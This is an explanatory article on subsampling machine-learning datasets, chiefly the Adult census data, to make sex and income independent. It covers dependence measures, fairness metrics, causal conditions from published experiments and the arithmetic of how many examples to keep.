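# Subsampling datasets to make a protected attribute and the label independent, and what this does to benchmarks

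## What it means to make a protected attribute and a label independent

In many machine-learning datasets, the outcome to predict is more common in one group of people than in another. The outcome is called the label, written Y. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, written A, which is a trait such as sex, race or age on which a system should not discriminate. Researchers sometimes remove the difference between groups by subsampling, which means keeping a chosen part of the dataset and discarding the rest. They discard examples until the outcome is equally common in every group.

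The Adult dataset is a convenient example of such a dependence. It covers 48,842 people from a March 1994 US Census Bureau survey, all aged 17 or older and working at least an hour a week. The task, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls Adult arguably the most studied benchmark (a dataset on which researchers compare methods) in machine learning.

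| | High income | Low income | Total | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 9,918 | 22,732 | 32,650 | 30.4% |
| Women | 1,769 | 14,423 | 16,192 | 10.9% |
| All | 11,687 | 37,155 | 48,842 | 23.9% |

Each of the four inner counts is the size of a cell, the set of examples that share one value of the protected attribute and one value of the label. The base rate is the share of positive labels, here high incomes, in a group or in the whole dataset. The counts reproduce the gap of 19.45 percentage points that *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) reported for the same totals of men and women. Other papers print slightly different numbers, usually because they use only part of the file, but the dependence between sex and income barely changes. The training portion in *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) has 1,179 high earners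 among 10,771 women and 6,662 among 21,790 men. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives 45,222 rows for the cleaned dataset.

### Measuring the dependence

A and Y are independent when the label has the same distribution in every group, so knowing a person's sex doesn't help predict income. In symbols, P(Y = high | A = man) = P(Y = high | A = woman). Equivalently, each cell's share of the data equals its row's share times its column's share. Men make up 66.8% of Adult and high earners 23.9%, so under independence about 16.0% of the dataset, or 7,813 people, would be high-earning men. The actual count is about 2,105 higher.

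Three common measures describe how far a dataset is from independence. Here, a and b are the numbers of men with high and low incomes, and c and d are the corresponding numbers of women.

- The difference in base rates is a/(a+b) − c/(c+d), which for Adult is 30.4% − 10.9%, or 19.5 points.
- The odds ratio is ad/bc. A man's odds of a high income are 9,918 to 22,732, or 0.436, and a woman's are 0.123, so the ratio is 3.56.
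- The phi coefficient is (ad − bc)/√((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)), the ordinary correlation between two variables that take only the values 0 and 1. For Adult it is 0.215.

All of these measures indicate independence exactly when ad = bc. The difference in base rates is ad − bc divided by (a+b)(c+d), so it is zero under this condition, as is phi. The odds ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. An odds ratio of zero means that cell a or d is empty, which is the most extreme kind of dependence.

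Kamiran and Calders chose the difference because it is easy to understand, but they acknowledged that one could argue equally well for a ratio or an information-based measure. The choice matters because the measures change differently when someone discards data.

### Why equal classes or equal groups do not suffice

Practitioners often call a dataset "balanced" without saying what they balanced. Class balancing makes the labels equally common. In Adult, this could mean discarding low earners at random until 11,687 remain, as many as there are high earners. Group balancing makes the groups the same size, here by discarding men at random until 16,192 remain. Joint balancing changes the cell frequencies until A and Y are independent. The table shows how many records each procedure would leave in each cell of Adult, averaged over random draws. For joint balancing, it uses the simplest form, in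 which all four cells are the same size.

| Version of Adult | Men, high | Men, low | Women, high | Women, low | Difference (points) | Odds ratio | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 9,918 | 22,732 | 1,769 | 14,423 | 19.5 | 3.56 | 0.215 |
| Class balancing | 9,918 | 7,150 | 1,769 | 4,537 | 30.1 | 3.56 | 0.267 |
| Group balancing | 4,919 | 11,273 | 1,769 | 14,423 | 19.5 | 3.56 | 0.240 |
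| Joint balancing | 1,769 | 1,769 | 1,769 | 1,769 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Class balancing increases the difference in base rates from 19.5 points to 30.1, while group balancing leaves it unchanged. Neither changes the odds ratio of 3.56. Discarding low earners at random multiplies b and d by the same fraction, which cancels out of ad/bc, and discarding men at random does the same to a and b. Applying one fraction to each sex and another to each income class also leaves the ratio unchanged, because it multiplies ad and bc by the same number. To reach independence, the share of examples kept has to depend on the combination of sex and income.

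Samples from Adult show this. *What is Different Between These Datasets?* (2024) compared 1,000 men with 1,000 women; 291 of the men and 101 of the women were high earners, almost exactly the original rates. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (2024), which used race as the group variable, describes removing 75% of one group at random "to create a more balanced experimental setting". Random removal makes the group smaller but, apart from chance, does not change its base rate.

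Nor does it help if classes and groups both come out equal. Kamiran and Calders illustrate their methods with 40 data points:

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured group | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Deprived group | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| All | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If 12 of the 20 points in one group have a positive label and 8 of the 20 in the other do, the groups are the same size and the two labels are equally common, but the attribute and the label are still not independent. The base rates are 60% and 40%, the odds ratio is 2.25 and phi is 0.2. Kamiran and Calders duplicate some points and remove others until each combination of group and label has 10. Subsampling alone would instead cut the two larger combinations from 12 to 8.

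A protected attribute and a label can be independent even when the groups and classes differ in size. In a dataset with 300 high and 700 low earners among the men, and 30 and 70 among the women, the label is independent of sex because 30% of each group are high earners.

### How a model exploits the dependence

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a person has a high income. By Bayes' rule, the person's odds equal their group's odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the person's other features are among the group's high earners than among its low earners. If a man and a woman both have a likelihood ratio of 3, his odds rise from 0.436 to 1.31, a probability of 57%, while hers rise from 0.123 to 0.37, a probability of 27%. A model that labels everyone above 50% positive will select him and reject her, even though the evidence from their other features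 is equally strong. This makes the model more accurate as long as the test population resembles Adult, and ordinary training rewards accuracy.

Joint balancing gives both sexes the same base rate of high income. Sex may still improve a model's predictions, because a feature such as education can predict high income more strongly in one sex than in the other, and balancing the four combinations of sex and income doesn't remove that difference.

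Deleting the sex column is the obvious alternative to subsampling, but it did not reduce the gap between predictions for men and women on the Adult dataset. Kamiran and Calders trained a decision tree, which classifies by a sequence of simple questions, and measured how much more often it labelled men positive than women. The gap was 16.48 percentage points with the column and 16.65 without it. Adult also records marital status and family role, with "husband" and "wife" among the values. These features are proxies, which carry information about the protected attribute without being it. On the 2001 Dutch census, deleting the column reduced the gap from 34.91 points to 17.92.

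### The metrics

The gap in that experiment is the selection-rate gap, the difference between groups in the share that a model predicts positive. It doesn't depend on the true labels. Many papers call it the demographic or statistical parity difference. Its sign varies by convention. Le Quy and colleagues subtract the protected group's rate from the other group's, while *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) does the reverse.

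Other metrics use the true labels. The true positive rate is the share of actual positives that a model classifies as positive, and the false positive rate is the share of actual negatives that it classifies as positive. A model satisfies equalized odds when both rates are the same in every group. Le Quy and colleagues measure the violation by adding the absolute differences in the two rates, which gives a number between 0 and 2. Barach also reports the difference in true positive rates alone.

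A group's selection rate equals TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p), where p is the group's base rate and TPR and FPR are the model's true and false positive rates for that group. If a model satisfies equalized odds, its selection-rate gap is therefore (TPR − FPR) times the difference in base rates. A perfect model has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so on Adult it satisfies equalized odds exactly but has a selection-rate gap of 19.5 points. As long as the label depends on the attribute, no model better than chance can both satisfy equalized odds and have a selection-rate gap of zero. When the two are independent, the base rates are equal, so any model that satisfies equalized odds also has a selection-rate gap of zero.

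Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy in the cell where it does worst. A "group" here is a cell, such as high-earning women, not a whole sex. A trivial model that predicts a low income for everybody shows why this metric is useful. On Adult, the model is right for 76.1% of people (69.6% of the men and 89.1% of the women). Because it never labels anyone positive, its selection-rate gap is zero and it satisfies equalized odds. But its worst-group accuracy is zero, because it is wrong about every high earner. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that such a model reaches 93% accuracy on Adult's Black members, and traces this to the high income threshold, which may also account for some published results on the dataset.

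### Changing what a model learns, or what a test measures

The idea of altering data to remove a dependence came from discrimination-aware data mining, which emerged as a field shortly before 2010. *Discrimination aware data mining* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2008) showed that discrimination can still occur after the discriminatory attributes are removed, if other background knowledge is available. *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy, 2009) then introduced the problem of finding an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given binary attribute. By 2011, Kamiran and Calders had several methods for editing the training data, including resampling each combination of attribute and label, and reweighting, which keeps every example but counts some more than others.

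These methods were meant to change what a model learns. Kamiran and Calders edited only the training data and evaluated every model on a natural test set, meaning an unedited random sample that keeps the frequencies of its source. Such a test set still contains the dependence between the protected attribute and the label, whether or not that dependence is spurious and so should be removed. A model that has stopped using the dependence will therefore usually lose accuracy on a natural test set.

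Kamiran and Calders showed that reducing a perfect classifier's selection-rate gap lowers its accuracy by at least the smaller group's share of the data times the reduction in the gap. For Adult, removing the gap entirely means a minimum loss of 0.332 × 19.45, or about 6.4 points of accuracy, equivalent to labelling some 3,150 low-earning women as high earners. If the total number of positive predictions must stay fixed, the minimum loss rises to 8.6 points. These figures assume that the recorded labels are correct, which Kamiran and Calders call debatable when the labels come from a biased process. On a test set where A and Y are independent, a perfect classifier has no selection-rate gap, so it doesn't lose any accuracy by meeting this requirement.

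Subsampling the test set changes the measurement but not the model. It produces a balanced test set, in which A and Y are independent, often with cells of equal size. Consider a model with a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 10% for both sexes. On the full Adult table, it selects 25.2% of the men and 15.5% of the women, a gap of 9.7 points. On a test set with four cells of equal size, it selects 35% of each sex.

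A balanced test set also prevents a model from scoring above chance by guessing the label from the attribute alone. On the class-balanced version of Adult, a rule that predicts a high income for every man and a low income for every woman is right 61.8% of the time, which could be mistaken for modest skill at predicting income. When the four combinations of sex and income are equally common, the same rule is right exactly half the time.

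Researchers balance some evaluation sets as they collect them, without discarding any examples. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* describes one such set, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, which contains photographs of parliamentarians from three African and three European countries. Its creators balanced it by gender and skin type so that others could test face-analysis software on it. This balance does not affect the software being tested, which its developers may have trained on data with any degree of dependence between the protected attribute and the label.

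## Deciding whether the dependence should be removed

In the Adult data, high incomes are 19.5 percentage points more common among men than among women. Whether to remove this difference depends on its cause, which the counts don't show. A dependence between a protected attribute and a label can come from how people collected the data, from past unequal treatment that the labels record, or from a real difference between groups that a system has to handle.

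### Where the dependence comes from

Data collection creates a dependence when some combinations of group and label are more likely than others to enter the dataset. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, suggest this may have happened in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The tax administration falsely accused thousands of parents of fraud, using a model that rated people without Dutch nationality as higher risks. Its training data relied heavily on tips from citizens. If citizens were quicker to report foreigners, the data overrepresented foreign fraudsters relative to Dutch ones.

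Subsampling can correct this kind of bias if, as Favier and colleagues assume, a person's chance of entering the dataset depends only on their group and label. Biased collection then multiplies the odds of a positive label by the same constant for everyone in a group, whatever their other features. Randomly discarding examples with a given group and label also multiplies that group's odds by a constant, so discarding the right fraction cancels the distortion. But choosing that fraction requires knowing the true base rates, which may differ between groups. The correction fails if collection depended on something else, for instance if citizens mostly reported foreigners in certain neighbourhoods.

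Unequal treatment is harder to undo because the labels are wrong. Favier and colleagues cite a US healthcare algorithm that used health costs as a stand-in for health needs. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so Black patients were sicker on average than white patients with the same risk score. Random discarding doesn't correct anybody's label. Suppose 300 of 1,000 women deserve a positive label but only 110 of them have one. The 890 recorded negatives then include 190 mistakes. Randomly discarding all but 257 of the negatives raises the women's base rate to 30%, but about 55 of those 257 labels are still wrong.

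Balancing may still help a model that learns from such labels. A model that can recognise the 300 deserving women from their other features would label them negative if trained on the original data, where 110 of them are labelled positive and 190 negative. It would label them positive if trained on the balanced data, where 110 positives and 55 negatives remain. This is consistent with the 2019 paper *Recovering from Biased Data*, which shows that under its model of labelling bias, reweighting recovers the best classifier, while requiring equal selection rates or equalized odds on the biased data does not. The example works only if the labelling mistakes are random among the deserving women. Balancing also doesn't help with testing, because a balanced test set would count the model's correct predictions for the 55 mislabelled women as errors.

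Breast cancer, for example, really is far more common in women, and a diagnostic system that ignored this would make worse predictions. Suppose that 1 in 100 women and 1 in 10,000 men at a clinic have it, and that a certain finding on a scan is 50 times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. A woman with this finding then has a 34% chance of having cancer, and a man has a 0.5% chance. A model trained on equal numbers of patients from each of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis would put both at 98%.

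In *No Fair Lunch*, Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) likewise argue that age is a recognised risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, so forcing a model to ignore it when reading brain scans would discard clinically useful information. They also note that breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue density differs, and balancing would leave that difference in place.

These cases can't be distinguished from the data alone. Jones and colleagues compare the Alzheimer's example with a dataset of skin lesions in which race predicts disease only because some racial groups have less access to dermatology clinics. Both datasets show a disease that is more common in one group, but the difference in the Alzheimer's data is not an artefact of who reached the clinic. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) similarly proves that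 no measure based only on the unwanted feature and the label can guarantee that removing the feature lowers a model's error.

As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining an unbiased setting in which people will use the model and asking whether the dependence would still exist. The answer matters for methods that strip information about the attribute from a model's internal representation. Jones and Glocker (2025) prove in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* that if the test data have the same distribution as the training data, such a method can't both remove information the model would have used and preserve everything useful for predicting the label. Removal can improve accuracy only if the dependence weakens or disappears where the model is used.

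The right choice for the Adult dataset depends on how the data will be used. The income gap was real in 1994, so a statistician who wants to fill in missing incomes from that survey should keep it. An employer who used the same data to set salaries would carry past inequality into new decisions.

### Definitions of a spurious correlation

Researchers often justify balancing by calling a correlation spurious, but they use the word in several ways. *UNMASK* (2026) defines a label y and an attribute value a as spuriously correlated whenever P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y). By this definition, the relation between sex and breast cancer is spurious. In statistics, a spurious relation is usually one that is not causal and arises from chance or a third variable.

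*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined 287 papers and found that only 12 used a causal definition of spurious correlation. The papers more often objected that a correlation would not generalize to new data (44%), was irrelevant to the task (36%), caused harm (28%) or was one that a human would not use (18%). Some papers gave more than one of these reasons.

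Knowing whether a correlation is causal doesn't settle whether to remove it either. Bell and Wang point out that tides and moonlight are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon, so one can help predict the other although neither causes the other. If an employer pays women less because they are women, sex does cause lower income, but few people would want a salary-setting model to preserve that relation. For correlations like the one between gender and occupation, Bell and Wang argue that researchers must decide whether a model should represent the world as it is or as it could be.

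### When joint balancing works

Even when removal is justified, balancing the data may not achieve it. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, derive conditions under which it does. They define the jointly balanced version of a distribution P as

Q(X, Y, Z) = P(X, Y, Z) · P(Y)P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

where X is the features, Y the label and Z the protected attribute, called A elsewhere. The fraction is a weight for each cell: the share that the cell would have under independence, divided by its actual share. In Adult, the weights are 0.79 for high-earning men, 1.09 for low-earning men, 2.19 for high-earning women and 0.85 for low-earning women. With these weights, both sexes have a base rate of 23.9%. Subsampling can produce the same distribution by keeping examples in proportion to the weights. Either way, the distribution of features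 within each cell, P(X | Y, Z), stays as it was.

Schrouff and colleagues want a model whose average loss stays the same when the relation between Z and Y changes, a property they call risk-invariance. They consider test distributions that have the same P(Y) and P(X | Y, Z) as the original but can have any P(Z | Y). They also want the model to be optimal, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on these distributions.

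Whether balancing achieves this depends partly on the direction of causation. In an anti-causal task, the label causes the features, as when a disease changes a scan or a digit determines the pixels in its picture. In a causal task, the features cause the label. For example, a review's text affects whether readers find it helpful, and education, occupation and working hours affect income in the Adult dataset.

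Let L be the part of the features that has causal links with the label but none with the attribute, and let R be the rest. In wildlife photographs, L would be the pixels showing the animal. R would include the background, along with features such as fur colour that depend on both the animal and its habitat. Balancing produces a risk-invariant and optimal model if two conditions hold in the original data:

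- R ⊥ {Y, L} | Z. Among examples with the same attribute value, R carries no information about the label or about L.
- L ⊥ Z | Y. Among examples with the same label, L carries no information about the attribute.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Under these conditions, the best predictor on the balanced data uses only L, so E_Q[Y | X] = E_Q[Y | L]. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so balancing might work without them. The result also applies only to an ideal predictor, and a real network may fail to separate L from R.

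Anti-causal tasks generally meet both conditions if the label and the attribute Z are related only through a common cause. Most causal tasks violate the second condition. For example, suppose a review is more likely to be rated "helpful" if it is well written or its readers are generous, and Z is related to its readers' generosity but not to the writing. Among reviews rated "helpful", the badly written ones probably had generous readers, so writing and Z are related within each label even if they are unrelated overall.

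### Four experiments with known causes

Schrouff and colleagues tested these predictions on data they had altered themselves, so they knew what caused each dependence. The first experiment used MNIST, and the task was to tell handwritten digits below 5 from the others. They replaced the top of each image with red or blue noise, using red for 95% of the images in one class and 10% in the other. They trained a small neural network on 30,000 of these images and another on 30,000 jointly balanced ones. The table gives each model's accuracy on data like its own training data, and its overall and worst-group accuracy on test data without the association.

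| Task | Training data | Accuracy, own distribution | Accuracy, no association | Worst group, no association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, coloured noise | Unbalanced | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| MNIST, coloured noise | Jointly balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Amazon reviews | Class-balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
| Amazon reviews | Jointly balanced | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |
| MNIST, second confounder | Jointly balanced | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
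| MNIST, entangled | Jointly balanced | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |

In this anti-causal task, balancing worked as the theory predicts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.380 to 0.836, and the balanced model scored about the same on both kinds of data. When the researchers tried to predict the colour of the noise from the network's last internal layer, they were right 99.6% of the time with the unbalanced model and 48.6% with the balanced one, which is no better than guessing.

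The Amazon experiment was a causal task in which a model predicted from a review's text whether readers had voted it helpful. Schrouff and colleagues added the suffix "xxxx" or "yyyy" to common words such as "the" and "my", depending on an artificial attribute that was correlated with the label through a hidden common cause. Joint balancing raised worst-group accuracy from 0.092 to 0.399, but accuracy fell from 0.658 to 0.574, which they considered a major drawback.

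Each model was tested on data like its own training data, so that comparison needs care. The class-balanced model could use the suffixes to score 0.658, but the suffixes were useless in the jointly balanced data. When both models were tested on the same data without the association, the jointly balanced model scored slightly higher, at 0.583 against 0.558. A later experiment is better evidence that balancing is not optimal here, because models trained with an added penalty on unbalanced data were more accurate than models trained with a similar penalty on balanced data.

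The other two experiments broke the first condition in an anti-causal task. In one, the researchers added a green cross to the left or right of each digit, and the cross's position was also correlated with the label. They then balanced only the noise colour against the label. The model relied on the cross, and its accuracy fell from 0.769 to 0.647 on test data in which neither mark was related to the label. A dataset of people could have the same problem if someone balanced sex but left another attribute, such as age, related to the outcome.

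In the training data for the entangled experiment, the label and the attribute jointly determined the colour. One colour appeared only when both were 0, so every training image with that colour had label 0. In the test data, the colour depended only on the attribute. A model that had learned to predict label 0 from that colour would misclassify every test image with that colour and label 1, which probably explains the worst-group accuracy of zero.

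Schrouff and colleagues also give a version of the entangled case that can be calculated by hand. Let the label Y and the protected attribute Z be independent coin flips, and let the only feature X be 1 if Y or Z is 1, and 0 otherwise. The label is always 0 when X = 0 and is 1 two-thirds of the time when X = 1, so the best predictor gives a probability of 0 or 2/3. Everyone with Z = 1 has X = 1 and receives 2/3, while people with Z = 0 receive 1/3 on average. The two groups have the same base rate but very different average predictions, even though the data are balanced.

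### Why balancing differs from deleting an arrow

Balancing can create dependences that the original data did not have. A causal graph represents causes as arrows between variables, and Schrouff and colleagues prove that balancing is not, in general, equivalent to deleting the arrows that connect the attribute to the label and leaving the rest of the graph unchanged.

A simplified version of Adult shows how. Suppose that sex affects income only through working hours. Of 1,000 men, 60% work long hours, and of 1,000 women, 20% do. Half of the people with long hours have a high income, regardless of sex, and so do 10% of the others. The base rates are then 34% for men and 18% for women. Joint balancing brings both to 26%, but it changes the chance of a high income among people with the same hours:

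| Chance of a high income | Men, long hours | Women, long hours | Men, shorter hours | Women, shorter hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 50% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| After joint balancing | 41% | 62% | 7% | 15% |

Balancing the data makes sex useful for predicting the label among people who work the same hours, which it was not in the original data. A model trained on the balanced data would therefore favour women over men with the same hours. Men and women also still differ in their hours after balancing, with about 57% of the men and 23% of the women working long hours.

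Balancing can interfere with another correction used alongside it. A common choice for the other correction is a regularizer, a term in the training objective that penalises a model for unwanted behaviour. Schrouff and colleagues used one that penalises differences between the groups' predictions. In a causal task like the Amazon one, L is independent of Z in the original data, so a model can satisfy the penalty and still use all of L. Balancing makes L depend on Z, so the penalty then pushes the model to discard useful information. Schrouff and colleagues confirmed the new dependence in a small simulation. After balancing, a test found no relation between Y and Z (p = 0.34) but a clear one between Z and a feature that had been independent of it (p < 0.0001).

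The Amazon results are consistent with this account. On unbalanced data, medium and high penalties made accuracy nearly constant across test sets with different associations, but on balanced data, medium penalties made accuracy vary more. For causal tasks of this kind, Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend using the regularizer without balancing the data first.

In the anti-causal experiments, a penalty that compares groups only among examples with the same label markedly improved worst-group accuracy in the entangled case. But with the green cross present, it reduced worst-group accuracy to chance, apparently because the model came to rely on the cross alone.

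### An experiment on photographs

With real photographs, nobody knows the full causal graph. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to detect blond hair in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. They report that half of the people not labelled male are blond, compared with about 7% of those labelled male. They compared training on the original data with training on a balanced subsample of 4,096 images, and evaluated both models on balanced data.

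Balancing raised overall accuracy from 0.791 to 0.839 and worst-group accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, but the worst group still trailed the overall figure by more than 16 points. To look for the cause, the researchers first pre-trained the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This raised worst-group accuracy to 0.726 but barely changed the equalized-odds gap, so a poor internal representation was unlikely to be the main problem.

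They then trained on the original data with a regularizer. The equalized-odds gap almost vanished, but worst-group accuracy fell to 0.146. Because accuracy had fallen similarly in the green cross experiment, they suspect that some other attribute also influences the result. This diagnosis is tentative because it assumes that the task is anti-causal, and they found no single attribute in the balanced data that clearly accounted for the gap.

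### Balancing too little or too much

An obvious remedy for the green cross is to balance more attributes. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that this leads to a dilemma for text. They start from a proposal to treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious, on the grounds that negation or sarcasm can reverse the meaning of any word.

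In a dataset of four film reviews, "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so no single word predicts the label. But a model can still memorise the pairs, and if it learns that "very good" is always positive, it will misread "not very good". Preventing this requires balancing pairs of words too, for example by adding a negative review that reads "very good". Once every pair is balanced, nothing in these reviews predicts the label. In general, if every combination of words is balanced, up to the length of the longest document, a model can't learn anything about the label from the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether balancing only some combinations would be useful.

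They also doubt that such a point would be desirable. Readers use default assumptions to fill in what a text leaves out, such as who is currently president, and balancing would remove these defaults.

The MNIST and CelebA experiments show that balancing too little is a risk for protected attributes. The risk of balancing too much is smaller than it is for language, because a language has many thousands of words that together make up the whole input, while sex is one attribute with a few recorded values. Making sex independent of income does not change the relation between education and income within each sex. But if someone also treats education, occupation, marital status and working hours as proxies for sex, and balances every combination of them against income, nothing in the table will predict income.

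The argument about defaults applies only partly to protected attributes. Schwartz and Stanovsky make an exception for social biases, accepting that there is reason to stop a model from learning those defaults. That exception suits an employer's salary model but not breast cancer prediction, because a doctor with little other information should assume that a woman is at higher risk than a man. The purpose of the prediction matters more here than whether the attribute is protected.

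*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) distinguishes irrelevant features from necessary ones. Changing a director's name in a film review does not change whether the review is positive, so the name is irrelevant. Removing the word "not" often does, so "not" is necessary even though it can't determine the label by itself. Joshi and colleagues argue that balancing can make a model perform equally well whatever the director's name, but can't be expected to make it perform equally well with and without "not", because the label depends on that word. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) also objects to treating all correlations between words and labels alike.

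A protected attribute can be irrelevant to the label, like a director's name in a movie review, or it can affect how other features should be read, like the word "not". Sex should be irrelevant in a salary model. In a model that reads breast scans, it is closer to the second kind, since the same pattern may mean something different in a man and in a woman.

### Questions to answer before discarding anything

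1. Will the dependence exist where people use the model, and should the model rely on it there? Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether a known biological mechanism explains the difference, and whether a medical ethicist would accept the use of the attribute. If the answers favour keeping the dependence, ordinary training on the full data is probably appropriate.
2. What produced the dependence? *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a chest X-ray dataset in which disease is more common in men, possibly because of physiology, demographics or past disparities in healthcare. It concludes that a domain expert has to examine the causes.
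3. Did the same standard apply to everyone's label? If not, Jones and colleagues recommend considering consistent relabelling. Subsampling keeps the wrong labels among the examples that remain.
4. Does the label cause the features, or do the features cause the label? Balancing is more likely to work in the first case. Adult mostly belongs to the second, so equal base rates there won't ensure that a model treats men and women with the same features alike.
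5. Which other attributes are related to the label, and do any features depend on both the label and the protected attribute? Either can leave a model unfair after balancing, including attributes that nobody recorded.
6. Will anyone apply a second correction, such as a regularizer? If so, they should choose it for the data as they are after balancing, since a penalty that suits the original data may remove useful information from the balanced version.

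## Choosing how many examples to keep

Making sex and income independent in the Adult dataset requires choosing the share of women, w, and the base rate of high income, p, in the data that remain. These fix the share of every cell: high-earning women must make up wp of the data, low-earning women w(1 − p), high-earning men (1 − w)p and low-earning men (1 − w)(1 − p). Dividing the number of examples available in each cell by the share that the cell needs gives four results, and the smallest is the size of the largest possible dataset with these shares. That dataset keeps every example in the cell that gives the smallest result and drops examples from the others as needed to match their shares.

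### Four designs for the Adult dataset

- Equal cells. Here w and p are both one half, so each cell needs a quarter of the data. Only 1,769 high-earning women are available, which allows 1,769 / 0.25 = 7,076 people.
- Original shares. Here w stays at 33.2% and p at 23.9%. High-earning women need 7.93% of the data, which allows 1,769 / 0.0793, or about 22,300 people.
- Fewer high-earning men. A woman's odds of a high income are 1,769 to 14,423, or 0.123. Men have the same odds if 2,788 high earners remain beside the 22,732 low earners, so 7,130 high-earning men go.
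- Fewer low-earning women. A man's odds are 0.436. Women have the same odds if about 4,055 low earners remain beside the 1,769 high earners, so 10,368 low-earning women go.

| Design | Men, high | Men, low | Women, high | Women, low | Total kept | Base rate | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, dependent | 9,918 | 22,732 | 1,769 | 14,423 | 48,842 | 23.9% | 33.2% |
| Equal cells | 1,769 | 1,769 | 1,769 | 1,769 | 7,076 (14.5%) | 50.0% | 50.0% |
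| Original shares | 3,567 | 11,340 | 1,769 | 5,624 | 22,300 (45.7%) | 23.9% | 33.2% |
| Fewer high-earning men | 2,788 | 22,732 | 1,769 | 14,423 | 41,712 (85.4%) | 10.9% | 38.8% |
| Fewer low-earning women | 9,918 | 22,732 | 1,769 | 4,055 | 38,474 (78.8%) | 30.4% | 15.1% |

All four designs keep every high-earning woman, so the larger ones don't measure a model's accuracy on that group any more precisely. The equal-cell design is so small mainly because it discards 92% of the low-earning men, even though Adult already has fewer of them than independence would require.

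The designs also lead to different decisions. In the earlier example, a man and a woman both have a likelihood ratio of 3, and their chances of a high income on the full data are 57% and 27%. An ideal model trained on any of the four designs gives them both the same chance, which is 27% after cutting high-earning men, 57% after cutting low-earning women, 49% with the original shares and 75% with equal cells. With a threshold of 50%, the model rejects both people if high-earning men were cut and selects both if low-earning women were cut.

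### Why cutting a single cell keeps the most

Sex and income are independent when ad = bc, where a and b are the numbers of men with high and low incomes, and c and d are the same counts for women. In the Adult dataset, ad is larger than bc. The task is to find the largest subset whose corresponding counts, a′, b′, c′ and d′, satisfy a′d′ = b′c′.

The largest independent subset keeps everyone in b and c. If a subset left some of them out, we could restore them, which would raise b′c′, and then restore people to a or d until a′d′ matched it. There are always enough people to do this, because b′c′ can't exceed bc, which is smaller than ad. The new subset would be larger and still independent.

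With b and c kept whole, a′d′ must equal the fixed product bc, and the goal is to make a′ + d′ as large as possible. When two numbers have a fixed product, their sum grows as they move apart, so the maximum is at one of the extremes, where either a or d is kept whole and all the removed examples come from the other cell.

Either way, the cut cell keeps a fraction bc/ad of its examples, which is 1 divided by the odds ratio. For Adult this is 1/3.56, or 28%. Since the fraction is the same for both cells, cutting the smaller one costs less. There are 9,918 high-earning men and 14,423 low-earning women, so the largest independent subset of Adult comes from cutting high-earning men. Sharing the cut is worse than either extreme: keeping 53% of both cells also produces independence, but leaves only 37,407 people. (These calculations ignore rounding, which in Adult shifts a base rate by less than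 a hundredth of a percentage point.)

Adding people could take fewer changes than removing them. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, consider the smallest number of records one must remove or add to reach independence. Finding this number is computationally hard in general, but for a two-by-two table it takes only arithmetic. In Adult, the minimum is to add 4,524 high-earning women, which raises the women's base rate to the men's 30.4%. Vologdin and colleagues estimate 4,574 changes with an approximate method that handles the data in blocks of 100 records. The two figures are close, perhaps partly by chance. The added records would have to come from new surveys, be copied from existing records or be invented.

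### The trade-off between size, class balance and group shares

Discarding examples cannot make sex and income independent in Adult without shrinking the dataset. If the subsample also keeps Adult's base rate and share of women, it can include at most 22,300 people, because there are not enough high-earning women for more.

Many more people can be kept if only one of the two shares must stay fixed. If the share of women must stay at 33.2% but the base rate can change, 39,341 people can remain, with a base rate of 13.6%. If the base rate must stay at 23.9% but the share of women can change, 37,275 can remain, of whom 19.8% are women. Compared with the largest independent subset, fixing the share of women removes 2,371 more people, fixing the base rate removes 4,437 more, and fixing both removes 19,412 more. *The Cost of Representation by Subset Repairs* (2024) similarly counts the extra deletions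 needed to satisfy a requirement on a group's share in data cleaning, where deleting inconsistent records can change how well the group is represented.

Equalizing group sizes can change the base rate. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) randomly undersampled the larger group in a set of US mortgage records and found that the overall outcome rate changed, because group and outcome were associated. The same step on Adult lowers the base rate from 23.9% to 20.7%.

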